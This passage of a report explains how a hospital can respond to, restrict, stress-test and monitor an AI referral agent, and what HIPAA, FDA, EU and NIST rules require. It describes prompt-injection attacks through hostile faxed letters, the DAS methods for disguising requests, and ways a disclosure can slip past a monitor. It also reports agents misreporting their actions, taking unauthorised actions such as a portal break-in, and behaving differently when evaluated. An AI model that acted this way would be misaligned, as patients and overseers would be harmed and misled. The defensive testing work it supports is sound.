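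This may partly reflect how hard such incidents are to detect. OpenAI told the October hearing that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of unintended actions by its agents, and some of those may be health organisations. Anthropic reported in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. It told the same hearing that it had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none.

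### How the hospital should respond

Suppose an alert at 02:14 shows that the referral agent opened patient B's results while working on patient A's letter, then sent patient A an unusually long message.

#### Confirm the problem and restrict the agent

The on-call analyst should compare the agent's log with the records in the EHR and the messaging system. The agent's own explanation is less reliable, since an agent in the study by Shapira and colleagues wrongly reported that it had destroyed a secret.

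This check needs a time limit, perhaps 15 minutes. If the analyst still can't tell whether the alert is real, it is usually safer to restrict the agent anyway, because staff can lift a restriction in the morning but may be unable to take back a message. A false alarm at night also does little harm, since most appointment messages can wait a few hours.

If the EHR shows lookups that don't match any letter, someone may have stolen the agent's access key. The analyst then has to disable the account, since restricting the agent's tools would not affect the thief.

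#### Preserve the evidence

Before anyone restarts the agent or clears its memory, the hospital should copy the original fax, the text that the model received, and the logs from every system involved. It should also save the agent's instructions, permissions and tool descriptions, and record the exact model version. If the full text of the agent's work is normally deleted after a few weeks, the hospital has to suspend the deletion. It should keep the copies where neither the agent nor its administrators can alter them.

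Good records also make it cheaper to trace what an agent did. OpenAI said its review covered 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. A hospital would have far less to search, but if its records lacked task numbers, staff might have to match thousands of chart lookups to letters by hand.

#### Find the patients and correct their records

Patient B may not be the only person affected. The hospital should search for other letters from the same fax number, charts that don't match their letters, and unusually long messages. The search should go back to the last date when staff know the agent was working properly, which may be well before the first alert.

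An attack on the referral rules could affect many more people. Suppose someone changed the wait for chest pain from two weeks to four months, and the hospital found the change 40 days later. If three referral letters for chest pain arrived each day, 120 patients would have the wrong appointment. The 78 whose letters arrived in the first 26 days would already have waited longer than two weeks. A clinician should review those patients first, while clerks rebook the other 42 before their two weeks run out.

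Staff should mark false chart entries as wrong and add the correct information, while keeping the originals for investigators. They also have to find copies, because correcting the local chart won't correct the error elsewhere if the agent sent a false diagnosis to an insurer or another hospital. A false entry that remains in the chart could also mislead the next agent that reads it.

#### Notify the people affected

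Patient B needs to know that someone else received her test results. Patients with delayed appointments need a new date and advice on what to do if their symptoms worsen. The hospital should also notify the practices whose letters it mishandled, and the agent's supplier, which may be able to warn other customers. The law may set deadlines for some of these notices.

Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". That seems right, provided the first notice separates what the hospital has confirmed from what it is still checking and gives a date for the next update. If a later finding contradicts the notice, as happened with the Medicare credentials, the hospital should send a correction to everyone who received it. If a notice to another organisation is urgent, someone should telephone a named person there and check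 that they understand it.

#### Restore the agent in stages

The hospital should fix the cause, repeat the attack on a test copy and check that the agent can still do ordinary work. It can then put the agent back into service with a clerk approving each booking and message.

If the agent handled 300 letters over three days without opening a wrong chart, the hospital could reasonably relax that control. But by the Wilson formula given earlier, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.3%, or more than one letter a day, so the hospital should keep monitoring stricter than usual for some weeks.

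### How much should the hospital restrict the agent?

ASD (2026) advises organisations to be able to interrupt or halt an agent and, where necessary, reverse its actions. A hospital can often contain a problem without halting everything. The table compares four restrictions for the referral agent, and its entries are judgements, not test results.

| Restriction | What the agent can still do | When it fits | Main weakness |
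|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one tool, such as messaging | Read charts and book visits | The harm depends on that tool | The agent may find another route, such as a booking note that patients can see |
| Require human approval for bookings and messages | All its usual work, more slowly | Staff suspect wrong bookings but don't know the cause | Reviewers may approve too quickly |
| Read-only access | Read letters and charts, and suggest bookings to a clerk | The agent has made wrong or unauthorised changes | It can still open the wrong charts |
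| Full stop | Nothing | The key is stolen, or no smaller restriction contains the harm | Letters wait until people take over |

OpenAI used the first approach after its own incidents. It blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and gave its agents stored copies of web pages instead. The agents could continue much of their research without connecting to anyone else's server.

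Requiring human approval for the agent's actions seems the least disruptive option because every task can continue, but reviewers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands. A clerk who sees only the proposed booking would have no reason to question a four-month wait. If staff suspect a fault in the referral rules, the approver needs the original letter and a trusted copy of the rules.

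Software outside the agent has to enforce every restriction. If the hospital only told the agent to stop sending messages, malicious instructions in a letter could override that order. Aviv Nahum, head of the security company Above Security, told Smalley and Greig when discussing the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents that a system that needs containing should not be responsible for containing itself. The hospital should test each restriction before launch, so that on-call staff know that it works and how to apply it.

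### Why stopping an agent can delay care

Stopping the agent completely prevents it from doing further harm, but the letters keep arriving. Suppose 100 come in each day and the remaining clerks can process 60, so the backlog grows by 40 a day. After five days, 200 letters are waiting, and a new letter will wait more than three days. After 20 days, the backlog is 800 letters and the wait is 13 days, almost the full two weeks that the rules allow for chest pain on exertion.

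The clerks can reduce the danger by handling urgent letters first. At one minute per letter, a nurse could read all 100 new letters in less than two hours, and the urgent ones could go straight to booking. The routine letters would still wait, but the chest-pain patients would not lose days to the backlog.

ASD's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* recommends that boards become more willing to accept brief outages of internet-facing services in return for faster security fixes. This makes sense for a portal that patients can use again an hour later. It is harder to apply to referrals, because work accumulates during a long outage.

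Even a short failure can interrupt several services at once. MediRecords' *Services Australia System Degradation* (2026) describes a fault at Services Australia in April that prevented users of the MediRecords clinical software from validating patients' identifiers. They lost access to national health records, electronic prescribing and Medicare claims. MediRecords reported that the problem was still unresolved at 2.02pm and was resolved at 5.18pm. No AI agent was involved, but a hospital's manual fallback could fail in the same way if it relied on the system that had gone down.

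Staff need to practise the written plan, because people forget how to do work that an agent has taken over. The hospital could switch the referral agent off for one morning every three months and have clerks process the letters. This would show how many letters they can handle in an hour, whether their calendar accounts still work and whether new staff know the referral rules. The clerks should work from a protected copy of the rules, since an attacker may have altered the folder that the agent uses. At least one rehearsal should begin at night, when the person who has to switch the agent off may never have done it.

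## How do stress tests and monitoring support each other?

When someone attacks the live referral agent, the hospital's testers gain an attack they know works. Each weakness the testers find gives the monitoring team something specific to watch for. By combining test and monitoring results, the hospital can also estimate how many successful attacks nobody notices.

### The cycle on the referral agent

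Suppose testers fax a letter with hidden instructions to the test copy of the agent, and in 4 of 20 runs it opens the results of a second invented patient. The hospital could then take these steps:

1. Fix the weakness, by having software outside the model refuse any chart that doesn't belong to the patient matched to the letter.
2. Write an alert rule that raises an alarm for a refused lookup, and also for a wrong lookup that somehow gets through.
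3. Replay the letter with the fix on, and check that the software refuses the lookup and raises the alarm.
4. Replay the letter on the test copy with the fix off, and check that the completed lookup also raises an alarm.
5. Save the letter and its expected result for future tests.

The replay with the fix turned off is easy to forget, but it tests whether the hospital's alert for completed lookups works. While the fix works, no wrong lookup completes, so without this replay the hospital would not find out that the alert was broken until the fix had also failed.

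*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a similar process in two stages. Testers first search freely for attacks that work, then turn selected attacks into reproducible tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every new release pass all the tests before it goes live. Testers should also check the agent's log after each successful attack. If they can't tell from the log what happened, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts that as a second finding.

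Monitoring should also inform testing, as the US standards agency NIST (2026) recommends. Suppose a real hostile letter gets through in March. The hospital replaces the patients' details with invented ones, keeps the rest of the model's input, and repeatedly replays the letter on a copy of the agent as it was in March. If the attack fails every time, the copy may differ from the live system in some important way. If it works, the testers save it and write variations.

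False alarms are useful too. If the new rule blocks a legitimate lookup of a mother's chart for a letter about her baby, the hospital can add an exception and save the letter as a test case for ordinary work the agent must be able to do.

### Planting attacks to measure the monitor

A monitor's alerts show only the attacks it caught. To measure what share of attacks the monitor catches, the hospital has to run a known number of test attacks.

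Airports already test screeners while they check real luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds pre-recorded images of guns, knives and bombs to some X-rays of real bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training. It also reports that planted targets can help people find rare real ones. The study tested visual search, so a similar benefit for analysts who read alerts is plausible but unproven.

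If the hospital plants 50 attacks and the monitor catches 40, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 67% to 89%. At one planted attack a week, this measurement would take almost a year.

Planting hostile letters is an inefficient way to test the alert for wrong lookups, because a good agent ignores most of them. If 3% of the letters succeeded, the hospital would need about 1,700 letters to produce 50 wrong lookups. A test program could produce them faster by signing in as the agent and opening the charts of invented patients who have no letter. This would test only the monitor, because the model isn't involved, and would also simulate an attack with a stolen access key.

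Planted attacks need safeguards because they run on the live system. The invented patients' portal accounts should belong to the hospital, and the attacks shouldn't take up real appointment slots. At least one person on duty should know about the exercise and be able to stop it, while the analyst who handles the alerts should not know.

The attacks also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some of the airport images look unrealistic, which could make the exercise less effective. The hospital would have the same problem if every planted letter came from one fax number, or if every invented patient had the surname "Test". Models may also detect such clues. NIST reports that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, and such models may behave differently in live use.

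### What a clean test proves

Suppose the repaired agent withstands 300 independent attacks. Its true failure rate could be zero, but an agent that failed 0.5% of the time would also have about a 22% chance of passing all 300. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact upper limit u for the true rate after n attempts with no successes:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

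For n = 300, u is 0.99%. When n is above 30, u is approximately 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this approximation to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The Wilson formula used earlier gives a higher limit of 1.3%, mainly because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end of the range, while the formula for u allows 5% at the upper end only.

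A limit of 1% means that 1,000 similar attacks could produce about 10 successes. If the monitor misses a fifth of them, two pass unseen:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 2

The table applies the same calculation to tests of other sizes:

| Attacks tested without a success | Upper limit of success rate | Successes in 1,000 similar attacks, at that limit | Unseen, if the monitor misses a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
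| 20 | 13.9% | 139 | 28 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 | 6 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 | 2 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.2 |

These are averages, so an unlucky hospital could have more than two undetected successful attacks even if the true rate was 1%. The monitor's catch rate is also uncertain. If it caught 40 of 50 planted attacks, its true miss rate might still be a third, which would raise the estimate from two to more than three. The successful attacks it does catch may still do harm before anyone reacts.

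### Where the calculation breaks down

The calculation covers only attacks like those in the test, and real attackers can use others. If all 300 test letters used blunt commands, the result would be weak evidence of how the agent handles a letter written like a physician's note. If an attacker found a style that worked half the time, 1,000 letters in that style would produce about 500 successes, not 10.

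The calculation also fails when the test and the monitor miss the same attacks. Suppose both detect disclosure by searching outgoing messages for a second patient's record number. A hostile letter makes the agent write "your sister's blood sugar is high", without the number. The test counts this as a successful defence, and the monitor raises no alarm. The hospital believes that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time and that it would notice most of those that do, but both beliefs are wrong for this kind of attack.

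*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives medical researchers similar advice. When a trial reports no side effects, researchers should ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, as well as how many patients were studied and for how long.

Using different people and evidence for the two jobs reduces this risk. Clinicians could read a sample of the agent's messages from the test without knowing which letters were hostile. The testers could also keep some attacks secret from the people who write the alert rules. Otherwise the rules may fit the test too closely, as happened when PIGuard was trained on examples from a benchmark. These steps don't remove blind spots that everyone shares, so the estimate of two unseen successes is best treated as a minimum for planning.

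### DAS: testing that adapts to the model

Rerunning a saved attack can show that an old weakness has returned, but it is less likely to reveal a new one. Some researchers therefore use AI agents to alter test cases during testing. The Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic (DAS) framework does this for medical models. Its developers introduced it in 2025 and published it in *Nature Health* in July 2026.

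Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, used DAS to test 15 models for robustness, privacy, bias and false statements. For robustness, they began with MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and kept 100 questions that each model had answered correctly. An attacking agent could then change a question in six ways:

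- replace the correct option with "None of the options are correct"
- reverse the question, for example by asking which treatment is not the best
- add plausible wrong options
- add an irrelevant story, such as a relative's illness
- add hints that favour a wrong answer, such as a claim that colleagues prefer it
- insert an impossible value, such as a body temperature of 48°C, and an option that says the text contains false information

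After each answer, the agent reviewed the conversation and chose another change to the question or a combination of changes. It stopped when the model answered incorrectly or after five rounds. It applied the changes to the original question each time so that the question wouldn't drift over successive rounds. Two physicians checked samples without help from the software and judged 96% of the reversed questions valid, but only 86% of those with added options.

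#### What DAS found

The median score on the unchanged exam questions was 86%. When DAS altered questions that the models had answered correctly, the models got a median of 94% of them wrong. Even the most robust model, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 69% wrong.

The team also made single changes to 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, a benchmark that physicians helped design. On average, the six strongest models broke, in 76% of cases, a rule they had followed before the change.

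The privacy test, which is more relevant to security, used 81 requests that would breach privacy law if a model fulfilled them. Models complied with 86% of the plain requests, and with 67% when instructed to follow HIPAA and the GDPR. DAS then disguised the requests that had failed, and the average leak rate reached 91%. The most effective disguise was a reminder to protect confidentiality, apparently because it made the requests look safe. A monitor should therefore not treat such wording as evidence of safety.

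#### How to read the 94%

The 94% figure shows that a high exam score is weak evidence of reliability under pressure, but it is not a failure rate for ordinary use. DAS gave each model several chances to fail. Reversing the question was enough on its own to make models fail 60% of the time. If a model had an independent 60% chance of failing each round, it would fail at least once in three rounds 94% of the time. Reversed questions are also harder than the originals, because a model had to name every option in the new answer to get credit.

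The reported 74% rate of false statements needs similar care. MCML's *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), an article from the Munich research centre involved in the study, explains that the test used difficult questions the team had selected because earlier models answered them falsely. It used no adversarial attacks.

The models, which include o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also old for late 2026, so the results don't show how GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5 would perform. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that developers could train models to resist the specific changes that DAS makes. The method will probably stay useful longer than the scores, provided testers keep adding new kinds of changes.

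#### What would change for agents

DAS grades only what a model writes, so it would miss an agent's harmful tool calls. For the referral agent, the changes would go into letters, charts and tool results, and the hospital would check what the agent did. The table shows how it could adapt four DAS methods:

| DAS method | Version for the referral agent | Safe result |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible value | The letter gives a date of birth in the future | The agent passes the letter to a clerk |
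| Irrelevant story | The letter mentions a brother's heart attack and gives his name | The agent opens only the patient's chart |
| Hint at a wrong answer | The letter claims that the clinic treats chest pain on exertion as routine | The agent still books a visit within two weeks |
| Reassuring privacy reminder | The letter asks for a relative's results "in confidence" | No results leave the hospital |

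The attacking agent would need to see the tested agent's tool calls to learn how close each attempt came. If the tested agent opened the brother's chart but sent nothing, the attacker could focus its next attempt on getting the message sent.

*CART* (September 2026) describes a framework that tests both models and agents. It stores each result and uses it to choose and write later attacks in the same run. Chen and colleagues had already used an attacking agent that rewrote failed attacks in simulated medical systems. Hospitals can build on existing tools. Microsoft's testing tool PyRIT can score an agent's tool calls, and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect can run agents with tools in an isolated environment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still recommends human testers, because automated ones miss some attacks that involve several steps or depend on context.

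### When to test again

Test results go out of date when an agent changes, so *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends giving security evaluations version numbers. The table lists events that should prompt a retest. The suggested tests are based on judgement.

| Event | What may have changed | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or instructions | The agent's response to the same letter | All saved attacks and ordinary letters |
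| New tool, or a new tool description | What the agent can do, and what text it reads | Attacks that use the tool or its description |
| New data source | Who can put text in front of the agent | Attacks placed in that source |
| Wider permission | Whether software still blocks a harmful action | Attacks that failed only because software refused a call |
| Reported attack, at the hospital or elsewhere | What attackers know | The reported attack, with variations |
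| Fixed date | Anything nobody announced | All saved attacks, plus new ones |

Kearns points out that a tool policy controls which tools an agent may call but not what those tools do. A compromised supplier could change the description or behaviour of an approved tool without breaking the policy. The hospital could record a digital fingerprint of each approved description and retest when it changes. The fingerprint would stay the same if only the tool's behaviour changed, so the hospital would also have to monitor the tool's results.

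#### What supports a fixed interval?

The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US coalition of healthcare organisations and suppliers, gives the clearest testing schedule for healthcare. Its *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) recommends red teaming high-risk and critical systems before launch, after material model updates, and at least once a year. Pan and colleagues go further and recommend an automatic DAS test after every model update.

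These recommendations rest on expert judgement, and neither source reports an experiment comparing intervals. NIST lists the best frequency for monitoring as an open question. The case for retesting after a change is stronger than the case for any particular interval, because a changed agent can behave differently.

If an unannounced change is equally likely on any day, and only the scheduled test would reveal the weakness it causes, the weakness will go undetected for half the time between tests, on average. An agent handling 100 letters a day would process about 18,000 letters before a yearly test found the problem, and about 1,500 before a monthly one. A sensible compromise would be to run the saved attacks automatically every month and pay people to write new ones once a year.

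The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests testing risky updates in shadow mode. The new version would read live letters alongside the old one, but its bookings and messages would not take effect. Staff could compare the two versions' proposed actions. The hospital would still need to plant hostile letters, since none might arrive during the trial. It would also need to keep the old version ready in case it has to switch back.

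### Where should limited money go first?

#### Restricting access by design

The best argument for restricting access is that it can stop an attack nobody has thought of. For example, the fixed appointment message suggested earlier could not include patient B's results, however cleverly someone words the letter. The restriction also works at night without anyone watching.

The evidence is fairly good. Kearns's redesign almost eliminated successful attacks outside the application's task. Kearns also cites CaMeL, a design that takes an agent's steps only from a trusted request, so that text the agent retrieves later can't change them. CaMeL solved most tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with provable security, though it made the agent somewhat less useful. In the referral agent, the hospital's fixed procedure could supply the steps, and the letter could supply only the details. *SoK* (2026),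 a survey of attacks on agents, says that least privilege and sandboxing apply directly to such systems but that developers underuse them.

Restrictions do little against a false letter that delays care, because judging urgency is part of the agent's job.

#### Testing before and after change

Testing can reveal a weakness before it affects a patient, and it can prevent a bad purchase. Chen and colleagues tested two medical agents that did ordinary work equally well. A hospital that chose the safer one would cut its exposure to indirect attacks by about 70% without building anything.

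Testing is the only way to find out in advance whether a restriction works as intended. But a test improves security only if someone acts on the result, and a passing result soon goes out of date. The evidence shows that tests find weaknesses in simulated systems, but not how many real incidents they prevent.

#### Watching live behaviour

NIST makes a good case for monitoring by pointing out that tests before release take place mostly in controlled environments, which can't reproduce everything that happens in real use. Records of live behaviour can also reveal past incidents. OpenAI discovered its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal only when it reviewed earlier runs.

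Monitoring has higher running costs than the other approaches. Participants in NIST's workshops said comprehensive monitoring is expensive, especially when agents do long tasks or people have to check the results. They also warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". An alert may also come too late unless software can act on it immediately.

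#### A suggested order

None of these studies compared the approaches on equal budgets, so which to prioritize is a matter of judgement. Restricting access should usually come first, because it reduces the number of attacks that succeed and do harm, while better monitoring may only reduce the number that go unnoticed. Restrictions also make monitoring easier by producing clear refusals.

The next priority should be a short stress test, partly to check the restrictions. Basic logging should start on the first day, because the hospital can't recreate missing records later. Scanning settings early is also worthwhile, since the audit in *Caging the Agents* found exposed access keys on live machines. More elaborate monitoring can wait until someone has time to read the alerts.

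The order of spending changes when most of the danger lies within the agent's task. If the hospital is mainly worried about false letters that delay care, it should first fund independent clinical checks and calls to referring practices.

### A small hospital with no security team

The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests that hospitals with fewer than 200 beds give AI oversight to an existing quality or compliance committee, with a part-time coordinator. It says they should rely mainly on the supplier's test evidence and add targeted tests of their own connections and of prompt injection. This advice is realistic, but the supplier's report may cover a different configuration from the hospital's. The coordinator should ask which model version and tools the testers used, whether they put attacks in scanned letters, how often attacks succeeded after many attempts, and what the supplier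 fixed afterwards. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of updates.

A small hospital could set up its referral agent as follows:

- The supplier limits each task to one patient's chart and each message to a time and place.
- Before launch, and after each major update, staff send 20 hostile letters about invented patients to a test copy.
- If the agent requests a second chart, software pauses that task until a clerk arrives in the morning.
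- Once a week, the privacy officer checks for charts that the agent opened without a matching letter.

A test with twenty letters can't prove that the agent is safe, but it would almost certainly reveal a weakness that worked half the time. If the weakness worked only 10% of the time, the test would still have an 88% chance of finding it, provided the letters used the right kind of attack.

The automatic pause is especially useful for a hospital with nobody on call, since it can stop the message to patient A without waking anyone. It will also hold a few harmless letters until morning, so urgent referrals need another route, such as a telephone line to a nurse. If the supplier can't provide these limits, the hospital could let the agent read letters and draft bookings while a clerk opens the charts and sends the messages.

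## What do laws and health bodies require, and who is responsible?

US law requires a hospital to record and review what its referral agent does with patient records, and to tell patients if their data reaches the wrong person. It doesn't expressly require the hospital to stress-test the agent. Most guidance specific to AI agents is voluntary, so a hospital's protection depends heavily on its contracts with suppliers.

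### What HIPAA requires now

The HIPAA Security Rule binds hospitals, insurers and other "covered entities", as well as their "business associates", meaning suppliers that handle PHI for them. The online code of federal regulations (eCFR) publishes the rule as *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*. Regulators last amended the rule's main safeguards in 2013, long before AI agents, but one provision fits them well. It says a hospital may give access only to "persons or software programs" that it has granted access rights.

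The audit controls standard, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems that contain or use electronic PHI. Another provision requires hospitals to regularly review audit logs and access reports. A hospital that stored the referral agent's logs but never read them would not comply. The rule doesn't define "regularly" or list what a log entry must contain, so a hospital could meet it with logs that lack the detail needed to reconstruct an attack. eCFR's *Technical safeguards* shows the same wording in July 2026.

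The evaluation standard, 164.308(a)(8), requires a periodic technical and nontechnical check of whether the hospital's security still meets the rule. The hospital must also respond to "environmental or operational changes" that affect security. A new model or tool would reasonably count as such a change. Maiti links this standard to settings drifting apart across a group of agents. The standard specifies no interval or method, so the hospital can choose whether to test the agent by attacking it or only inspect its settings.

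The best legal argument for a stress test comes from a hospital's two broader duties to carry out an "accurate and thorough" risk analysis and to protect PHI against reasonably anticipated threats. By late 2026, a hospital would struggle to argue that nobody could have anticipated prompt injection, which OWASP ranks as the top risk of language models. A test with hostile letters would be good evidence that the hospital had taken the threat seriously. This is an interpretation of the rule, though, and a small hospital may be able to justify doing less, because the rule allows for differences in size, cost and technical capability.

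The rule also requires a plan for continuing critical work in an emergency. The manual process for referrals could be part of that plan, since the hospital may have to switch the agent off.

### When must the hospital notify patients?

eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (164.404) requires a hospital to notify affected patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 calendar days after it discovers a breach. Maiti instead describes the limit as 60 days from the disclosure, a difference that matters when breaches take months to find.

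The 60-day deadline can start before anyone at the hospital notices the breach, because the rule treats a breach as discovered on the first day that the hospital knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. If an alert showed the lookup of patient B's results in March and nobody read it until June, a regulator could argue that the 60 days began in March.

The rule presumes that any use or disclosure it does not permit is a breach, with a few exceptions. To rebut this, the hospital must show a low probability that the data was compromised. It must consider at least four factors: the kind of data, who received it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. The hospital bears the burden of proof, so a missing log entry makes its case harder to prove.

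Three of the invented hospital's incidents show how differently the rule can apply:

- **Patient B's results go to patient A.** This is almost certainly a breach. The results are identifiable, and the attacker wanted them and received them. The hospital must notify patient B, and because fewer than 500 people are affected, it can report the breach to the government in a yearly return.
- **The agent opens four wrong charts and discloses nothing.** The answer is less clear. One exception covers unintentional access by a person who acts in good faith and within their authority, but the agent is not a person and went beyond its authority. The hospital might still show a low probability of compromise if its logs prove that no one saw the data.
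- **Someone changes the referral rule for chest pain.** This may not be a breach at all, because nobody obtained or disclosed PHI. It is still a security incident, which the hospital must respond to and document. But the breach rule might not require a letter to the patients whose appointments are late, even though they face the greatest danger.

If a breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must report it to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) at the same time as it sends letters to the patients. If more than 500 of those patients live in one state, the hospital must also notify prominent local media.

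### What happened to the planned revision?

In January 2025, HHS proposed a major revision of the HIPAA Security Rule. *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) would require vulnerability scans every six months and, at least once a year, penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system. Hospitals would also need an inventory of their technology, a map of how PHI moves through their systems and a yearly compliance audit. Each business associate would have to verify its safeguards every year, with a written analysis by an expert.

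None of this is law as of December 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that HHS received nearly 5,000 comments and moved the planned final rule from May 2026 to July 2027. HHS also reclassified the rule as a "long-term action". According to LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people, agencies use this category when they expect no regulatory action within 12 months. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) suspects that HHS will adopt only the less controversial parts.

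The EHR Association, the suppliers' trade group, wants HHS to start again with a new proposal. In *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), published in November, it objects that the draft requires organisations to follow "authoritative sources" on matters such as passwords without naming any. The objection is fair, though the association's members have an interest in the outcome because they would have to meet the new requirements. The association recommends a set of healthcare security practices that the government and industry maintain together. The main publications on these practices date from 2023 and would need an update to cover agents in much detail.

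Even the full proposal would not clearly require a stress test of the referral agent, because a penetration tester might try to break into the agent's server without faxing the agent a hostile letter.

HHS finished a different HIPAA rule on 19 November 2026. The Michigan Health & Hospital Association's *HIPPA Privacy Rule Changed to Support Coordinated Care* describes changes to the Privacy Rule, which governs how organisations may use and share PHI. The new rule does not include the delayed security requirements.

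### When is an agent a medical device?

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The law excludes software for administrative support, such as appointment scheduling and billing. It also excludes some software that advises clinicians, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

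A referral agent that only finds free appointment slots would probably fall under the administrative exclusion. An agent that reads symptoms and decides how urgently a patient needs a cardiologist is harder to classify. If no clinician reviews its decision, the exclusion for advice to clinicians would not apply. The supplier should determine whether the agent is a medical device before launch and explain its reasoning to the hospital, because an added feature could turn an administrative tool into a medical device.

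The maker of a device that can connect to the internet must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan to find and fix security weaknesses after sale. It must also supply updates and a list of the device's software components. The FDA's guidance recommends that manufacturers do penetration testing and repeat it at intervals after release, but does not require it. Maiti notes that the guidance does not address autonomous agents.

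Hospitals must also report to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days if a device may have contributed to a patient's death. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer within the same period. If an agent counts as a medical device, an attack that made it delay urgent care could trigger these duties even if HIPAA's breach rule did not apply.

### What applies in Europe?

The EU's AI Act will require continuous monitoring of high-risk AI systems and reports of serious incidents. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as many medical devices. An agent that only books routine visits may fall outside both groups.

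The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities, and less after a death. A hospital, as deployer, must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, so vague instructions could lead to weak monitoring. The hospital must also suspend the system if it appears dangerous and tell the provider about serious incidents.

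Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is less than the average time healthcare organisations take to identify a breach.

The GDPR already requires organisations to test the effectiveness of their security measures regularly, where appropriate to the risk, but does not prescribe a method. They normally have 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator. An American hospital may have up to 60 days to notify patients and HHS.

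Norway's guidance is more specific, but advisory. Helsedirektoratet recommends more extensive monitoring for systems with more autonomy, so the referral agent would warrant closer supervision than a tool that drafts letters. It also advises health services to check new model versions against a fixed set of test data and to reconsider their security tests when a system gains new functions. Most examples in the guidance concern software that helps clinicians make decisions, so a hospital would have to add its own checks on tool calls and outgoing messages.

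In England, two NHS safety standards apply to health software generally. DCB0129 covers suppliers and DCB0160 covers organisations that deploy the software. Both groups must identify and manage clinical hazards, so a hospital could treat a falsified referral as one. But the standards focus on patient safety and do not explain how to test an agent against attacks.

### What do government and sector bodies advise?

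Maiti wrote in March 2026 that no published regulatory guidance covered the specific security needs of autonomous agents in healthcare. Much more advice has appeared since, but most of it is voluntary or written for every industry. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced guidance on adopting agents, issued jointly with the National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

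NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. According to ExecutiveGov, the initiative aims to promote industry-led standards, support open protocols for agents and advance research on their security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury lists testing and assurance among the initiative's topics and says it could influence procurement requirements. However, hospitals cannot wait for the results. In late October, NIST was still publishing a blog series on managing agents' identities. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second part.

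The most relevant federal advice on incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), also came out in October. It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and may apply to those that deploy them. The practices include checking that monitors work, keeping evidence, and verifying containment before an agent resumes work.

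Its definition of a "control incident" covers significant actions that break an operator's limits when neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take them. The referral agent's search through five charts might qualify, but an attack by hostile letter, an important case for hospitals, would not. A hospital that uses the document should apply the same response plan to both.

Health organisations have issued their own advice. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association's framework uses four questions about which clinical tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable. These questions are useful before purchase, but they don't replace a security test. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on responsible AI with the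 Coalition for Health AI. It covers data security and continued monitoring of AI in general. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide covers testing most fully.

### Does any text expressly require adversarial testing?

None of the binding rules in the table expressly requires a hospital to attack-test an agent that is already in use.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who has to act | Testing |
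|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | Binding | Hospitals, insurers and their suppliers | Periodic evaluation, by any suitable method |
| Proposed HIPAA revision | Not law | The same organisations | Yearly penetration test |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Advice | Device manufacturers | Penetration tests, repeated after release |
| GDPR | Binding | Organisations that handle personal data | Regular testing of security measures, by any suitable method |
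| AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed | Providers and deployers | Testing before sale, then monitoring |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Binding | Developers of the most capable models | Adversarial testing of the model |
| Health Sector Coordinating Council guide | Advice | Healthcare organisations | Red teaming before launch, after major updates and yearly |
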